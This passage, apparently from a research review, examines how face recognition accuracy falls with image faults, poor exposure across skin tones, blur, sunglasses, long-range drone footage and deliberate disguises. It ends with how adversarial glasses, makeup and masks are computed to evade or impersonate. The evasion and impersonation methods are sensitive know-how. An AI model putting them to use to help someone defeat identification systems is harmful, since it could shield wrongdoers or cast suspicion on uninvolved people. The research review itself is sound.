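| Shot noise | 86.70% | 70.20% |
| Random blocks over the picture | 98.43% | 86.13% |

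AdaFace still works well when brightness or contrast changes, or when blocks hide part of the face. Noise and poor focus cause far more errors, although people can often still recognise a face under light noise. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the models' heavy reliance on fine detail, which noise corrupts.

The brightness result is less reassuring than it looks, because editing the brightness of a good picture doesn't reproduce the conditions of a dark street, where the sensor also produces more noise. Shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light at the sensor, is closer to those conditions, and it lowered AdaFace's score by 13 points.

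A high score on clean photographs did not guarantee a high score on degraded ones. FaceNet, a much older model than AdaFace, scored 94.30% on out-of-focus pictures, seven points above AdaFace, and also did better with fog and motion blur. An agency that expects a particular kind of image degradation would have to test for it.

The test was also easier than real use, because Kang and colleagues found and aligned the faces in the original photographs before adding faults such as fog. A working system would have to find faces in the degraded images themselves.

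### Refusing an image and matching it wrongly

The commercial services from Aliyun, iFLYTEK and Tencent do have to find the face, and they often found none and returned an error. Kang and colleagues counted these errors separately. In the table, the first figure for each service is the share of inputs that produced this error, and the second is its accuracy on the rest.

| Fault | Aliyun | iFLYTEK | Tencent |
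|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 99.7% | 0%, 98.0% | 0%, 99.8% |
| Changed contrast | 35.0%, 99.8% | 17.9%, 96.3% | 4.6%, 99.3% |
| Fog | 44.3%, 99.2% | 7.4%, 92.2% | 17.1%, 97.6% |
| Snow | 24.1%, 99.4% | 12.7%, 93.3% | 14.4%, 98.8% |
| Out of focus | 9.6%, 98.6% | 1.2%, 88.6% | 5.6%, 96.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 90.0%, 99.2% | 71.8%, 91.7% | 48.9%, 95.9% |
| Random blocks | 39.9%, 97.9% | 29.5%, 86.9% | 40.4%, 98.8% |

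With random blocks over the picture, each service gave the right answer about 60 times in 100. In the remaining cases, Aliyun refused to answer 40 times and was wrong once, while iFLYTEK refused 30 times and was wrong nine times. Kang and colleagues also report an overall accuracy that counts refusals as failures, on which iFLYTEK scores slightly higher (61.2% against 58.8%). That measure is reasonable for someone trying to get into her own building, but misleading for a police search, where a wrong answer may point detectives to a stranger and a refusal gives them no name to follow up.

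Software on a street camera can leave faces unprocessed without anyone noticing, so a low count of false alerts may mean that it tells people apart well or that it processes very few of the faces in front of the camera.

Kang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on each dataset. An operator who sets one threshold for all weathers may do worse.

### Exposure and skin tone

OODFace damages the picture and reports one accuracy figure, so it can't show which of the two errors grows. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured each error separately at different exposures. They used MORPH, a collection of 127,319 mugshots of African American and Caucasian men and women, taken under nominally controlled indoor light. They sorted the pictures into five classes by the brightness of the skin on the upper face. The darkest 5% and the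 brightest 5% formed the end classes, and the middle 70% formed the central one.

For each of two matchers, they set a threshold at which one comparison in 10,000 between different Caucasian men gave a false match. They then applied it to everyone. With an openly available matcher trained with ArcFace, the false matches per 100,000 comparisons were:

| Group | Both pictures in the middle class | Both at one extreme | One dark, one bright |
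|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | 9.6 | 25.5 (brightest) | 5.2 |
| Caucasian women | 35.9 | 101.4 (brightest) | too few pairs |
| African American men | 37.4 | 46.2 (darkest) | 16.8 |
| African American women | 327.3 | 518.8 (darkest) | 136.2 |

Face recognition software is more likely to match two strangers if both pictures are too dark or both are too bright. In one pair that Wu and colleagues show, the similarity score between two strangers was 0.005 with good exposure and 0.339 when both pictures were under-exposed. This happens because poor exposure leaves less variation in skin brightness to tell people apart. In pictures of African American men, skin brightness deviates from its own average by 35 steps on the 0 to 255 scale when the exposure is good, but by only 24 in the darkest pictures. A commercial matcher showed the same pattern, although the rise was small for African American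 women.

If one picture is dark and the other bright, similarity scores fall for pictures of different people and fall even further for pictures of the same person. A fixed threshold then produces fewer false matches and more misses. The false match rate (FMR) therefore depends on whether both pictures have the same fault. Comparing a dark probe image with a well-lit passport photograph mainly risks a miss, but an agency whose stored photographs are also dark is more likely to name the wrong person.

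Exposure accounts for only part of the difference between groups. Even among photographs in the middle exposure class, the ArcFace model falsely matched African American women 34 times as often as Caucasian men. The ratio was 2.7 with the commercial matcher, which falsely matched African American men less often than Caucasian men. Both matchers compared the same photographs, so the photographs alone can't explain gaps that differ this much between matchers.

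Lighting can also lower same-person scores for people with light skin. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, compared pairs of pictures of the same woman in MORPH and found lower scores for Caucasian women than for African American women. At least 2,197 of the 10,941 photographs of Caucasian women were so over-exposed that a quarter or more of the facial skin was nearly white. When the researchers kept only the 1,000 pairs from each group whose two pictures were closest in brightness, the average score rose by 4.2% for Caucasian women and 1.4% for African American women, and the gap between the groups shrank by nearly half.

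Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person until the brightness of the face falls between 160 and 205, where the matchers separated people best. About 60% of the pictures of Caucasians in MORPH were already in that range, compared with 24% of the pictures of African American men and 28% of those of African American women.

Using such a range to reject photographs would be a mistake, because automatic quality checks can misclassify dark skin as bad lighting. The German Federal Office for Information Security introduced OFIQ, a free program that scores face photographs for defects from 0 to 100. It treats a face as under-exposed if a large share of its pixels have values from 0 to 25. In *Detection and Mitigation of Bias in Under Exposure Estimation*, Dörsch, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024) ran it on 5,311 photographs with normal exposure. The average score was above 99 for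 people the dataset labels Asian, Caucasian or Indian. For those it labels African, the average was 87, and some well-lit pictures scored as low as 1.

Dörsch and colleagues consider rejecting a properly lit picture the more serious of the check's two possible mistakes. A traveller whose picture really is too dark can turn towards the lamp, but she can do nothing if the booth rejects a properly lit one, and may reasonably feel discriminated against.

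A network trained on 59,062 computer-generated face images to recognise under-exposure directly raised the average for well-lit African faces to 99.6. With each method set to miss under-exposed faces at the same rate as it wrongly flags well-lit ones, the network's error rate was 7%, compared with 11% for OFIQ, 9% for a commercial product and 37% for a method from a 2010 technical report. However, the test set had only 35 under-exposed pictures of African faces, too few to show reliably how often the network overlooks bad light in that group.

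### Blur, sunglasses and both at once

Surveillance cameras often record faces blurred or small, while police gallery photographs are sharp. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, recreated this mismatch with the MORPH mugshot dataset. They took each person's latest mugshot as the probe image, degraded it, and searched for the person among older mugshots with three open matchers.

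Blurring images or reducing their number of pixels lowered the scores between pictures of the same person but hardly changed the scores between strangers. With a fixed threshold, the main result would be more misses. In a search without a threshold, the error is instead that a stranger ranks first. At the strongest blur, the ArcFace model ranked a stranger first in more than 1% of searches for women in both groups. When the whole face crop was 28 pixels square, it did so in more than 10%. MagFace and AdaFace, which were designed to take image quality into account during training, were affected in the same way.

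Sunglasses can do as much damage as heavy blur while leaving a picture that looks perfectly good. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, used a phone app to draw dark glasses onto 15,088 high-quality photographs, so that nothing else differed between the two versions. For comparison, they chose a level of blur and a low resolution (37 pixels square) that reduced same-person scores by about as much as the glasses did. They searched for 575 women and 575 men, all of whom were in the gallery. The AdaFace model put a stranger first for this many people:

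| Change to the probe image | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 3 | 0 |
| Blur | 1 | 0 |
| Low resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 26 | 9 |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 19 | 5 |

Sunglasses and blur together lower scores by about the sum of their separate effects, but the number of mistakes rises much faster. On these photographs, the right person initially scores well above the nearest stranger. One fault narrows that gap but barely changes the ranking, and a second closes it for the people whose gap was smallest. A system can therefore pass separate tests for blur, low resolution and sunglasses and still fail on a blurred picture of someone wearing sunglasses.

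The counts are small because the gallery is small, and Tian and colleagues expect more mistakes with more people enrolled. Drawn-on glasses may also understate the problem, since real sunglasses in an older collection lowered same-person scores more than drawn ones did, possibly because of reflections on the lenses.

One remedy is to draw sunglasses on every gallery photograph before searching for someone who wears them. Sunglasses reduce the right person's lead over the nearest stranger, and this method recovered between 28% and 38% of the lost lead. Scores between strangers appear to have risen too, as expected when every face has sunglasses, so an operator should not keep the old threshold. Training on more photographs of people in sunglasses helps more directly. Tian and colleagues' detector found sunglasses in only about 116,000 of the roughly four million photographs in a widely used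 training collection. In smaller training runs, raising the share of such photographs from none to 23% reduced the number of searches that ranked the wrong person first by 43% for women and eliminated these errors for men.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, NIST drew digital masks onto travel photographs and used them to test algorithms written before the pandemic. Misses rose sharply, especially when the mask covered more of the nose, while false matches stayed level or fell slightly. Developers then adapted their software, and the algorithms they submitted by 2022 missed far fewer masked people.

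There is less evidence on hats, partly because the rules keep them out of official photographs. *Facial Metrics for EES (EESFM)* (Merkle, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022), a survey of photograph checks for European border control, lists head coverings as a defect to screen for, separately from objects that hide the face. The closest edit to a hat in OODFace adds a fringe of hair together with glasses. It lowered AdaFace's accuracy by half a percentage point, to 99.31%, and SphereFace's by five points, to 93.15%. The edit does not reproduce the shadow a brim casts over the eyes, or the extra part of the face it hides from a high camera.

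Most of these experiments start from a good photograph and add one or two faults. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) warns that its own results come from artificial faults, whereas real surveillance images usually combine an awkward pose, a covering, a facial expression and bad light. Long-range footage tests recognition under these real combinations.

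### Long range and drones

The main source of such footage is BRIAR, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It aims to identify people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, and from towers and drones. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes BRIAR recordings made by cameras up to 1,000 metres away and by drones flying as high as 400 metres, with viewing angles of up to 50 degrees. The subjects' eyes are between 15 and 100 pixels apart in the images.

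A longer lens puts more pixels on a distant face but doesn't remove the distortion caused by atmospheric turbulence. Pockets of warmer and cooler air between the camera and the face bend the light by different amounts, which blurs the face and distorts its proportions. One eye may shift relative to the other from one frame to the next.

Moving a drone farther away at the same height makes its viewing angle less steep, but it also makes the face smaller in the picture. A drone 100 metres up and 100 metres away along the ground looks down at 45 degrees. At 400 metres away, the angle falls to 14 degrees, which is much easier to recognise a face from, but with the same lens the face is about a third as wide in the picture.

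Liu and colleagues built a system called FarSight for these conditions. It finds and follows each person through a video, repairs the face images, and combines many frames into one template. The difficult part of the test has 1,619 video tracks of 424 people, all filmed from long range or from a raised camera. The results below come from tracks in which the face is visible. Each gallery held fewer than 900 people.

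| Measure | FarSight 1.0, face only | FarSight, face only | FarSight with gait and body shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person wrongly rejected, at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 | 51.5% | 33.6% | 16.9% |
| Right person not among the first 20 candidates | 36.4% | 20.0% | 4.5% |
| Right person missed, when 1% of searches for absent people return a match | 69.7% | 57.1% | 44.9% |

The newer version is clearly better, but its face matcher still rejects a third of genuine pairs. On mugshots, the median developer's algorithm in NIST's test rejects fewer than one in 200, at a false match rate (FMR) a hundred times stricter. The last row is the relevant one for a watch list, and it shows that face matching alone misses more than half of the people it should find, even though the gallery has no more people than a large school.

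NIST independently compared systems on BRIAR footage in its Face in Video Evaluation, which NIST says includes people who never face the camera directly. The gallery held one frontal photograph each of at most about 1,100 people. With the threshold again set so that 1% of searches for people not in the gallery returned a match, FarSight missed 32% of the people it should have found. A system from another BRIAR team missed 54%, and two leading commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. FarSight did better here than in its developers' own test, possibly because this gallery included high-quality pictures resembling mugshots. Its developers had also trained it on other recordings from the programme, an advantage the commercial vendors may not have had.

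Repairing the images helped little. On an earlier version of the test, FarSight's correction for turbulence lowered the share of genuine pairs rejected, from 37.1% to 35.9%, and left the share of people missing from the first 20 candidates almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues warn that restoration software may invent facial features and so change the apparent identity. To limit this, they trained the repair and the recognition together, and they skip the repair when a classifier marks it as unnecessary. When Kang and colleagues tried three restoration methods on OODFace, the methods improved recognition for some image faults, including noise, and worsened it for others.

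Other recent work also finds that distance is still a serious obstacle. *GaitFace* (2026), a dataset for identifying people at a distance, tests four current open models. All four did very well on high-quality images, but the paper calls such models "practically ineffective" at the dataset's long range. The abstract of *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* says that recognition "still suffers greatly" at extreme distances and when the camera is raised or on a drone.

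Accuracy can fall sharply when a camera rises by only a metre or two. In *Non-frontal face recognition using GANs and memristor-based classifiers* (2026), an experimental system's accuracy on drone photographs fell from 70% at a height of 3 metres to 51% at 4 metres and 40% at 5 metres. The classifier is a prototype for unusual low-power hardware, so a mainstream matcher would probably score higher at every height. The decline still illustrates how quickly the view deteriorates as a nearby camera rises above the face. Generating an artificial frontal view from each picture raised accuracy by up to 82% in relative terms, but the results also varied more.

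*TransFIRA+* (2026) reports that modern networks can still recognise faces in many of the visibly degraded frames in BRIAR. This is one reason to let a system combine frames from a whole video instead of relying on a still an officer has picked by eye. However, Liu and colleagues report a single figure for all the difficult footage, so their results don't show at what distance or angle a particular face stops being recognisable.

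## Dazzle makeup and physical disguises

Some people deliberately try to hide their faces from face recognition. The best-known method, dazzle makeup, is named after the painted warships of the First World War.

### Painted ships

In 1917, as German submarine attacks increased, Britain began painting its ships in bold geometric patterns known as dazzle. The patterns were meant to make a ship's course and speed hard to estimate, not to hide it, because paint can't reliably hide a ship in the changing light and weather at sea. Torpedoes of the time travelled at about 35 knots, so a submarine captain needed both estimates to aim at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived.

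Meese and Strong (2025) report in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* that about 4,000 merchant ships and over 400 warships were painted in dazzle camouflage, at a cost of £2.5 million, or more than £225 million in 2024 money. After the First World War, the British concluded that there was no clear evidence that the paint had ever confused the enemy. The Americans pointed out that the enemy had sunk only 1% of their painted ships, but they did not compare this with the losses among unpainted ones.

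In 1919, Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first quantitative experiment on dazzle camouflage. His observers looked through a periscope at model ships painted in 12 dazzle designs and turned a dial to show where they thought each ship was heading. He reported errors of up to about 60° for the dazzle designs and almost none for models in plain grey or black.

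Meese and Strong, of Aston University, reanalysed Blodgett's data and found a much smaller effect. They discarded 40 of the 288 results, mostly because of faulty arithmetic or errors over 90°, which suggested that the observer had mistaken the bow for the stern or misjudged which end was nearer. They also found that Blodgett had averaged the sizes of the errors and ignored their direction, which mixed two illusions. Dazzle patterns with converging lines make the bow seem to turn away from the viewer, an effect called twist. A distant ship of any colour also tends to look as if it is sailing parallel to the horizon. The two illusions add up when the ship is approaching and work against each other when it is departing.

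In Blodgett's data, the average error was 31.4° for approaching ships and 18.0° for departing ones. If h is the error from the horizon illusion and w is the error from the twist, which the paint causes, then h + w = 31.4° and h − w = 18.0°. The horizon illusion therefore accounts for about 25° and the paint for only about 7°.

Blodgett's plain ships should still have shown the horizon illusion, but he reported almost no error for them. Meese and Strong therefore showed 16 people photographs of his models and copies edited to make the ships grey. The horizon illusion was 19.4° for both versions, and the paint changed the bow's apparent direction by only about 3° compared with grey. Meese and Strong consider Blodgett's results for the plain ships unreliable.

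Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024) had already found a similar result in *Dazzle camouflage*, using a computer model of the liner Mauretania. The strongest of their five patterns produced a twist of about 10°, while the horizon illusion was largest on the plain grey ship. In simulated torpedo attacks based on these errors, the patterns had little or no overall advantage over grey. Dazzle might have helped a fast ship against an experienced captain who was less subject to the horizon illusion.

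Scott-Samuel, Baddeley and colleagues (2011) found in *Dazzle Camouflage Affects Speed Perception* that dazzle can also distort perceived speed, mostly at high speeds. However, Lovell and colleagues note that the key speed in that experiment was 20° of the visual field per second. A 100-metre ship travelling at full speed a kilometre away covers 0.7° per second.

Blodgett's experiment went wrong mainly because he had no reliable results for unpainted ships. Tests of face disguises likewise need reliable results for undisguised faces, and some lack them.

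### CV Dazzle and the Viola-Jones detector

In 2010 Adam Harvey, then a student at New York University, borrowed the name "dazzle" for his master's thesis. CV Dazzle, short for computer vision dazzle, combined blocks of high-contrast makeup with hair styled across the face. He advertised it as "camouflage to computers and decoration to humans".

Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle*, his account of the project, that the first looks targeted one program, the Viola-Jones face detector, then very widely used. Viola-Jones slides a window across the picture at many sizes and compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. On most faces, the band across the eyes is darker than the cheeks below, and the bridge of the nose is lighter than the eyes on either side. Each comparison that matches a typical face adds to the window's score. The detector runs the comparisons in 20 to 25 stages and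 drops a window as soon as it scores too low at any stage. This makes the program fast, because most windows contain no face and fail early.

Suppose the eye band has an average brightness of 90 and the cheeks 150. The cheeks are 60 steps lighter, which counts as evidence of a face. If makeup darkens the cheeks to 80 and pale hair across the eyes raises that band to 140, the cheeks are now 60 steps darker and the comparison counts against a face. Enough reversals in a single stage will make the detector discard the window, although a person can still easily see the face.

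Harvey tested five looks against four versions of the detector and reports that they blocked it in 19 of the 20 combinations. The exception was the first look, which a version built for side views detected. That version might have missed faces in front-facing portraits even without makeup, and Harvey gives no results for the same people without it. He also warns that the photographs were posed and evenly lit, and that overhead light would move the shadows and change the outcome.

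Harvey has since complained that writers confuse face detection with face recognition. The original looks were meant to stop detection, and were not designed to change the template if a detector found the face anyway. His 2010 announcement promised protection from "face detection, tracking and recognition", but the looks could prevent recognition only by preventing detection. Harvey says they were not designed for neural-network detectors, systems that build a 3D view from several cameras, or cameras that work beyond visible light. He estimates that security systems stopped using Viola-Jones between 2013 and 2016, and since 2016 he has advised against using the five looks.

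A neural-network detector can often find a face from the parts that makeup doesn't cover, because its training photographs usually include faces in deep shadow, behind glasses or half covered by hair. It also doesn't depend on a short list of brightness comparisons that makeup can reverse.

In *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016), Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie uploaded pictures of disguised faces to Facebook. Its detector found a face in dazzle-style makeup and another behind glasses fitted with infrared lights meant to wash out the image. It missed some other faces with these disguises, but the researchers did not measure how often. In a larger test with ordinary photographs, the detector still found 94% of the faces after the researchers darkened the pictures as far as their filter allowed.

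In 2020 Harvey designed two new looks for an exhibition, this time "to break convolutional neural network face recognition". He says that defeating these networks, the usual kind for images, requires disrupting the geometric relationships between the parts of the face. His published test results, however, cover only the first five looks. He later told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that CV Dazzle would need a redesign to work against new algorithms and that he was no longer developing it.

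### Ordinary makeup, face paint and tattoos

Everyday cosmetics make recognition somewhat less reliable. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) had volunteers walk past two cameras connected to a recognition system. The system identified them in 47.57% of video frames when they wore no makeup and in 33.73% when they wore natural-looking makeup applied at random. The random makeup was a control for makeup that a computer had designed to defeat the system.

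A fall of 14 percentage points in the recognition rate per frame makes little difference to someone who stays in view for several seconds. If each frame were an independent attempt, a person recognised in 33.73% of frames would have about a 2% chance of getting through ten frames without a match. The true chance is higher because frames are not independent: a bad angle lasts for several of them. An operator may also require several matching frames before an alert. Nitzan Guetta's summary was that normal makeup did not fool the models.

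Face paint and tattoos can cover much more of the face. For *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of photographs from the internet, each showing one person with and without a tattoo or paint. In 29% of the pairs, the tattoo or paint covered more than two thirds of the face. The researchers tested the photographs on three face detectors, two programs that score image quality, and two matchers, one open and one commercial. Tattoos and paint affected detection, quality scores and matching, especially when they covered a large area.

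The comparison between small and large coverage is more reliable than the comparison with unpainted faces. Ibsen and colleagues took the unpainted faces from two other collections of controlled photographs, so some of the difference in match scores may come from the lower quality of pictures found online. The results also matter for people who aren't trying to hide. If a passport office or employer checks photographs with software that scores a tattooed face as poor quality, the person may be unable to enrol.

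### Seven disguises in front of a camera

*Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* by Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) is the most thorough test of non-computational disguises. In a two-hour workshop, six product designers came up with 120 ideas for things a person could wear to avoid recognition. The researchers did not discuss the technology's capabilities with them, because they wanted ideas that didn't depend on computing knowledge. They merged similar ideas, kept 50, and in spring 2021 tested mock-ups on their own faces against two recognition models in DeepFace, a free software package. They counted a mock-up as a success only if it defeated every combination of model and camera they tried, and 19 did.

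Petrelli and colleagues concluded that the models relied mainly on the eyes and the bridge of the nose. The successful disguises hid those areas, while masks and false features that left them visible failed. Most of the makeup also failed, possibly because it emphasises features rather than hiding them. One geometric pattern worked both as makeup and as light projected onto the face.

The team then built seven disguises. Three were snoods, tubes of thin fabric pulled up over the face, printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The fourth was a pair of safety goggles, an idea from a researcher whose phone wouldn't unlock when they wore a dusty pair. The other three had lights the wearer could switch on: glasses that shone at the camera, a "halo" hat with white lights under the brim, and a "rainbow" hat that threw moving colours onto the face.

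The lighted disguises were weaker than the mock-ups for reasons of comfort and safety. The team replaced the glasses' original ultraviolet or infrared light with a few points of visible light. The rainbow hat's coloured lights replaced a projected geometric pattern. In hindsight, Petrelli and colleagues say it was a mistake to put the product ahead of the technology.

In the first trial, 14 white participants walked towards cameras placed high in the corner of a hall, above a corridor door, and at face height, as at a passport gate. At the gate, both models identified every undisguised participant and stayed above 70% accuracy for seven of the disguise conditions. In the hall, the better model exceeded 70% only for undisguised people and those wearing the halo hat with its lights off. A high camera and patchy light already made recognition harder, so the researchers ran the larger trial at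 the gate, the hardest test for the disguises.

That trial had 39 participants: 22 white, nine brown (from India) and eight black (from Nigeria). Each walked towards the camera once undisguised and once in each disguise, with the lighted disguises tested both switched on and switched off. The gallery held one good frontal photograph of each participant. The software took two frames per second and returned the person whose photograph matched the most frames.

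In 2023 the team ran all 429 clips through 54 configurations of DeepFace, combining six recognition models, three face detectors and three distance measures. In January 2024 they ran the same clips through three newer models. The table shows the share of clips in which the software identified the right person, with the 2023 result first. Each figure comes from the configuration that did best for that group and disguise.

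| Disguise | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100% | 89%, 100% | 88%, 100% |
| Halo hat, off | 82%, 91% | 89%, 100% | 88%, 100% |
| Halo hat, on | 55%, 45% | 78%, 100% | 75%, 88% |
| Rainbow hat, off | 64%, 100% | 78%, 100% | 62%, 88% |
| Rainbow hat, on | 68%, 76% | 89%, 100% | 75%, 88% |
| Glasses, off | 73%, 86% | 89%, 100% | 62%, 100% |
| Glasses, on | 59%, 73% | 89%, 100% | 62%, 88% |
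| Snood with crosses | 48%, 95% | 56%, 100% | 50%, 100% |
| Goggles | 40%, 68% | 44%, 89% | 43%, 38% |
| Snood with blobs | 33%, 90% | 33%, 89% | 25%, 50% |
| Snood with lines | 18%, 76% | 33%, 100% | 25%, 62% |

The snoods and goggles worked best in 2023, but a year later the newer models could recognize faces despite most of them. QMagFace, which takes image quality into account when comparing faces, produced most of the best results in 2024.

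These figures overstate the software's accuracy in practice, because they come from the best configuration for each disguise and ethnic group, and no operator could switch configurations that way. Many of the 2023 configurations did much worse, and several never identified anyone in a snood. Even for undisguised white participants, accuracy was 100% with the best configuration but 73% with the tenth best.

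The gallery also held only 39 people, so Petrelli and colleagues enlarged it to 3,000 with photographs from the LFW collection and repeated the test with a single QMagFace configuration. In this table, the first figure is for the gallery of 39 and the second is for the gallery of 3,000.

| Disguise | White | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 95% | 100%, 100% | 88%, 88% |
| Halo hat, on | 32%, 24% | 89%, 89% | 75%, 75% |
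| Snood with crosses | 95%, 68% | 100%, 75% | 88%, 75% |
| Goggles | 50%, 24% | 67%, 11% | 38%, 12% |
| Snood with blobs | 71%, 30% | 78%, 75% | 38%, 38% |
| Snood with lines | 62%, 20% | 78%, 75% | 0%, 12% |

The larger gallery made undisguised people only slightly harder to find, but it made the goggles and several of the snoods much more effective. With more strangers in the gallery, a covered face is more likely to match one of them better than it matches the wearer's own photo. The improvement between 2023 and 2024 in the first table is therefore a weaker guide to results with a police gallery than it appears.

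The halo hat showed the clearest difference by skin colour. In the 2024 test, switching on the lights cut the best accuracy for white participants from 91% to 45%. Petrelli and colleagues explain that the bright light made the nose and the outline of the face disappear on pale skin, much as over-exposure does. They also say that the lighted hats made black participants easier to recognise, but their figures barely support this. In 2023 the software recognised seven of the eight black participants with the halo hat's lights off and six with them on. The rainbow hat's lights raised the number from five to six, still below the seven recognised without a disguise.

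With groups of eight and nine, one person changes a result by 11 or 12 percentage points. The small groups may also explain why the newer models did better on brown and black participants than on white ones. In the original gallery, each white participant could be confused with 21 other white people, but each black participant with only seven other black people.

When the software failed, it often matched the face to someone else. It wrongly matched white participants to one bearded Indian man 55 times when they were undisguised and about 950 times when they wore disguises. Since there were ten disguised clips for every undisguised one, the rate of these errors rose by around 70%. A disguise can therefore protect its wearer by drawing suspicion onto an uninvolved person, although a strict threshold would suppress some of these weak matches.

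Petrelli and colleagues used only free software that ran on their own computer, because they had promised participants that no company would receive images of their faces. They acknowledge that commercial systems perform better. They also used a high-quality webcam instead of a security camera.

### Clothing, software updates and standing out

Several companies sell clothing with patterns that they say confuse face recognition. The security writer Bruce Schneier fears that most of it is "security theater", meaning it makes people feel safer without protecting them. Schneier (2026) argues in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that there is no reason to trust such products without serious testing. Even clothing that passes a test may not fool the next version of the software.

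A printed shirt is also unlikely to fool a face matcher, because the matcher receives a crop of the face that contains little or none of the shirt. The pattern can therefore hardly change the template, though it might interfere with an earlier step or with a different kind of program. John Magee, a computer scientist at Clark University, told Communications of the ACM about T-shirts that break up the patterns detectors look for. A shirt might, for example, make a pedestrian look more like a car, which could hide her from a program that looks for people, but a face matcher could still identify her.

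The other disguises fit Schneier's point about updates. Harvey's looks targeted a detector that security systems abandoned within about six years. The best 2023 configuration was 33% accurate on white participants wearing the blob-patterned snood, but a year later newer models reached 90% on the same clips. Magee expects developers to respond to any popular disguise by adding pictures of it to their training data. Operators can also keep recordings, so a person who gets past the software today may be identified later with a better model.

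A disguise also makes the wearer easier for people to notice. Wilber and colleagues point out that distinctive faces are easier to remember, which defeats the purpose for someone who wants to stay anonymous in the street. Erik Learned-Miller, who helped create the LFW test, said that makeup "that makes you look like a mime artist won't help" a person trying to be inconspicuous. Snoods also attract attention, though goggles might pass unnoticed on someone dressed as a maintenance worker, as Petrelli and colleagues imagined. Being noticed may be part of the point for someone protesting publicly against surveillance, but it is a serious drawback for someone avoiding the police or a stalker.

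A person who defeats face recognition can still be tracked in other ways. Learned-Miller describes face recognition as one source among several, alongside phone and payment records. Hair colour alone may be enough to tell a person apart from three others, though not from 50. Acquaintances can also identify someone. When Facebook's software found a face it couldn't recognise, it could prompt the uploader's friends to name the person.

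## Patterns computed to fool a face matcher

The designers who worked with Petrelli and colleagues relied on their own judgement, and most of their mock-ups failed. A computer can instead search for a disguise by making small changes to a pattern and keeping those that move the match score in the desired direction. Researchers call pictures altered this way adversarial examples. Since 2016 they have printed such patterns on glasses and masks and copied them onto faces with makeup and paint.

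### What the computer searches for

Let x be a photograph of the wearer, r the pattern, and f the network that turns a picture into a template. The computer adds the pattern to the photograph and compares the new template with a stored one, using the cosine score. It has one of two aims:

Evasion: choose r so that cos(f(x + r), the wearer's own template) is as low as possible

Impersonation: choose r so that cos(f(x + r), the target's template) is as high as possible

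The computer usually averages the score over several photographs so that the pattern doesn't depend on one exact pose. Evasion is easier than impersonation because it works with any template far enough from the wearer's own, whereas impersonation requires a template close to one particular person's.

A computed pattern can change a match score much more than a random one because its small effects all add up. A colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels contains 37,632 brightness values. Suppose, in a simplified, invented example, that changing any one value by one step moves the score by 0.00001. Random changes of two steps mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.004. If the computer instead changes every value by two steps in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by about 0.75.

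How well the search works depends on what the attacker knows. With a copy of the model, she can calculate which way to change each pixel. Kilany and Mahfouz call this a white-box attack and doubt that it is often possible in practice, since developers rarely release the details of their models. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no copy, but she may be able to submit pictures and use the scores that come back. Otherwise, she has to compute the pattern on a different model and hope it also works on the real one.

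### Glasses, makeup and masks

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) tested printed glasses frames on two networks to which the researchers had full access. One network chose from a fixed list of 10 people and the other from a list of 143, and for each face they gave every person a confidence between 0 and 1. Three of the researchers wore the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly.

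Evasion succeeded in 80% to 100% of the pictures. One wearer needed larger frames to fool the ten-person network, possibly because only he wore glasses in its training photographs. Impersonation was less consistent. The last column counts only pictures in which the network's confidence in the target passed a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

| People on the list | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with a threshold |
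|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 | Woman, 24 | Male colleague, 24 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 | Man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

These networks had to choose from a short list of people, which makes impersonation easier than against a large gallery. The team's test of Face++, a commercial service, was easier for the same reason, since they had set it up with ten people. Using digitally drawn glasses and only the scores that Face++ returned, they succeeded in all four impersonations they tried, after submitting an average of 25 to 134 pictures.

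Five years later, Guetta and colleagues tested evasion on 20 volunteers walking past cameras in a corridor. For *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, they used FaceNet to compute natural-looking makeup for each volunteer, and a makeup artist applied it. The cameras' recognition system used LResNet100E-IR, the strongest of the three networks in Peña's expression tests. It recognised the volunteers in 1.22% of frames, compared with about a third when they wore makeup applied at random.

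Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask*, computed a single pattern for everyone and printed it on fabric face masks. Thirty people walked down a corridor towards a security camera. The system, an ArcFace network with 100 layers, recognised them in this share of frames:

| Worn on the face | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.8% |
| Ordinary blue mask | 53.0% |
| Mask with random colours | 54.8% |
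| Mask printed with a man's lower face | 30.9% |
| Mask printed with a woman's lower face | 28.4% |
| Mask with the computed pattern | 5.7% |

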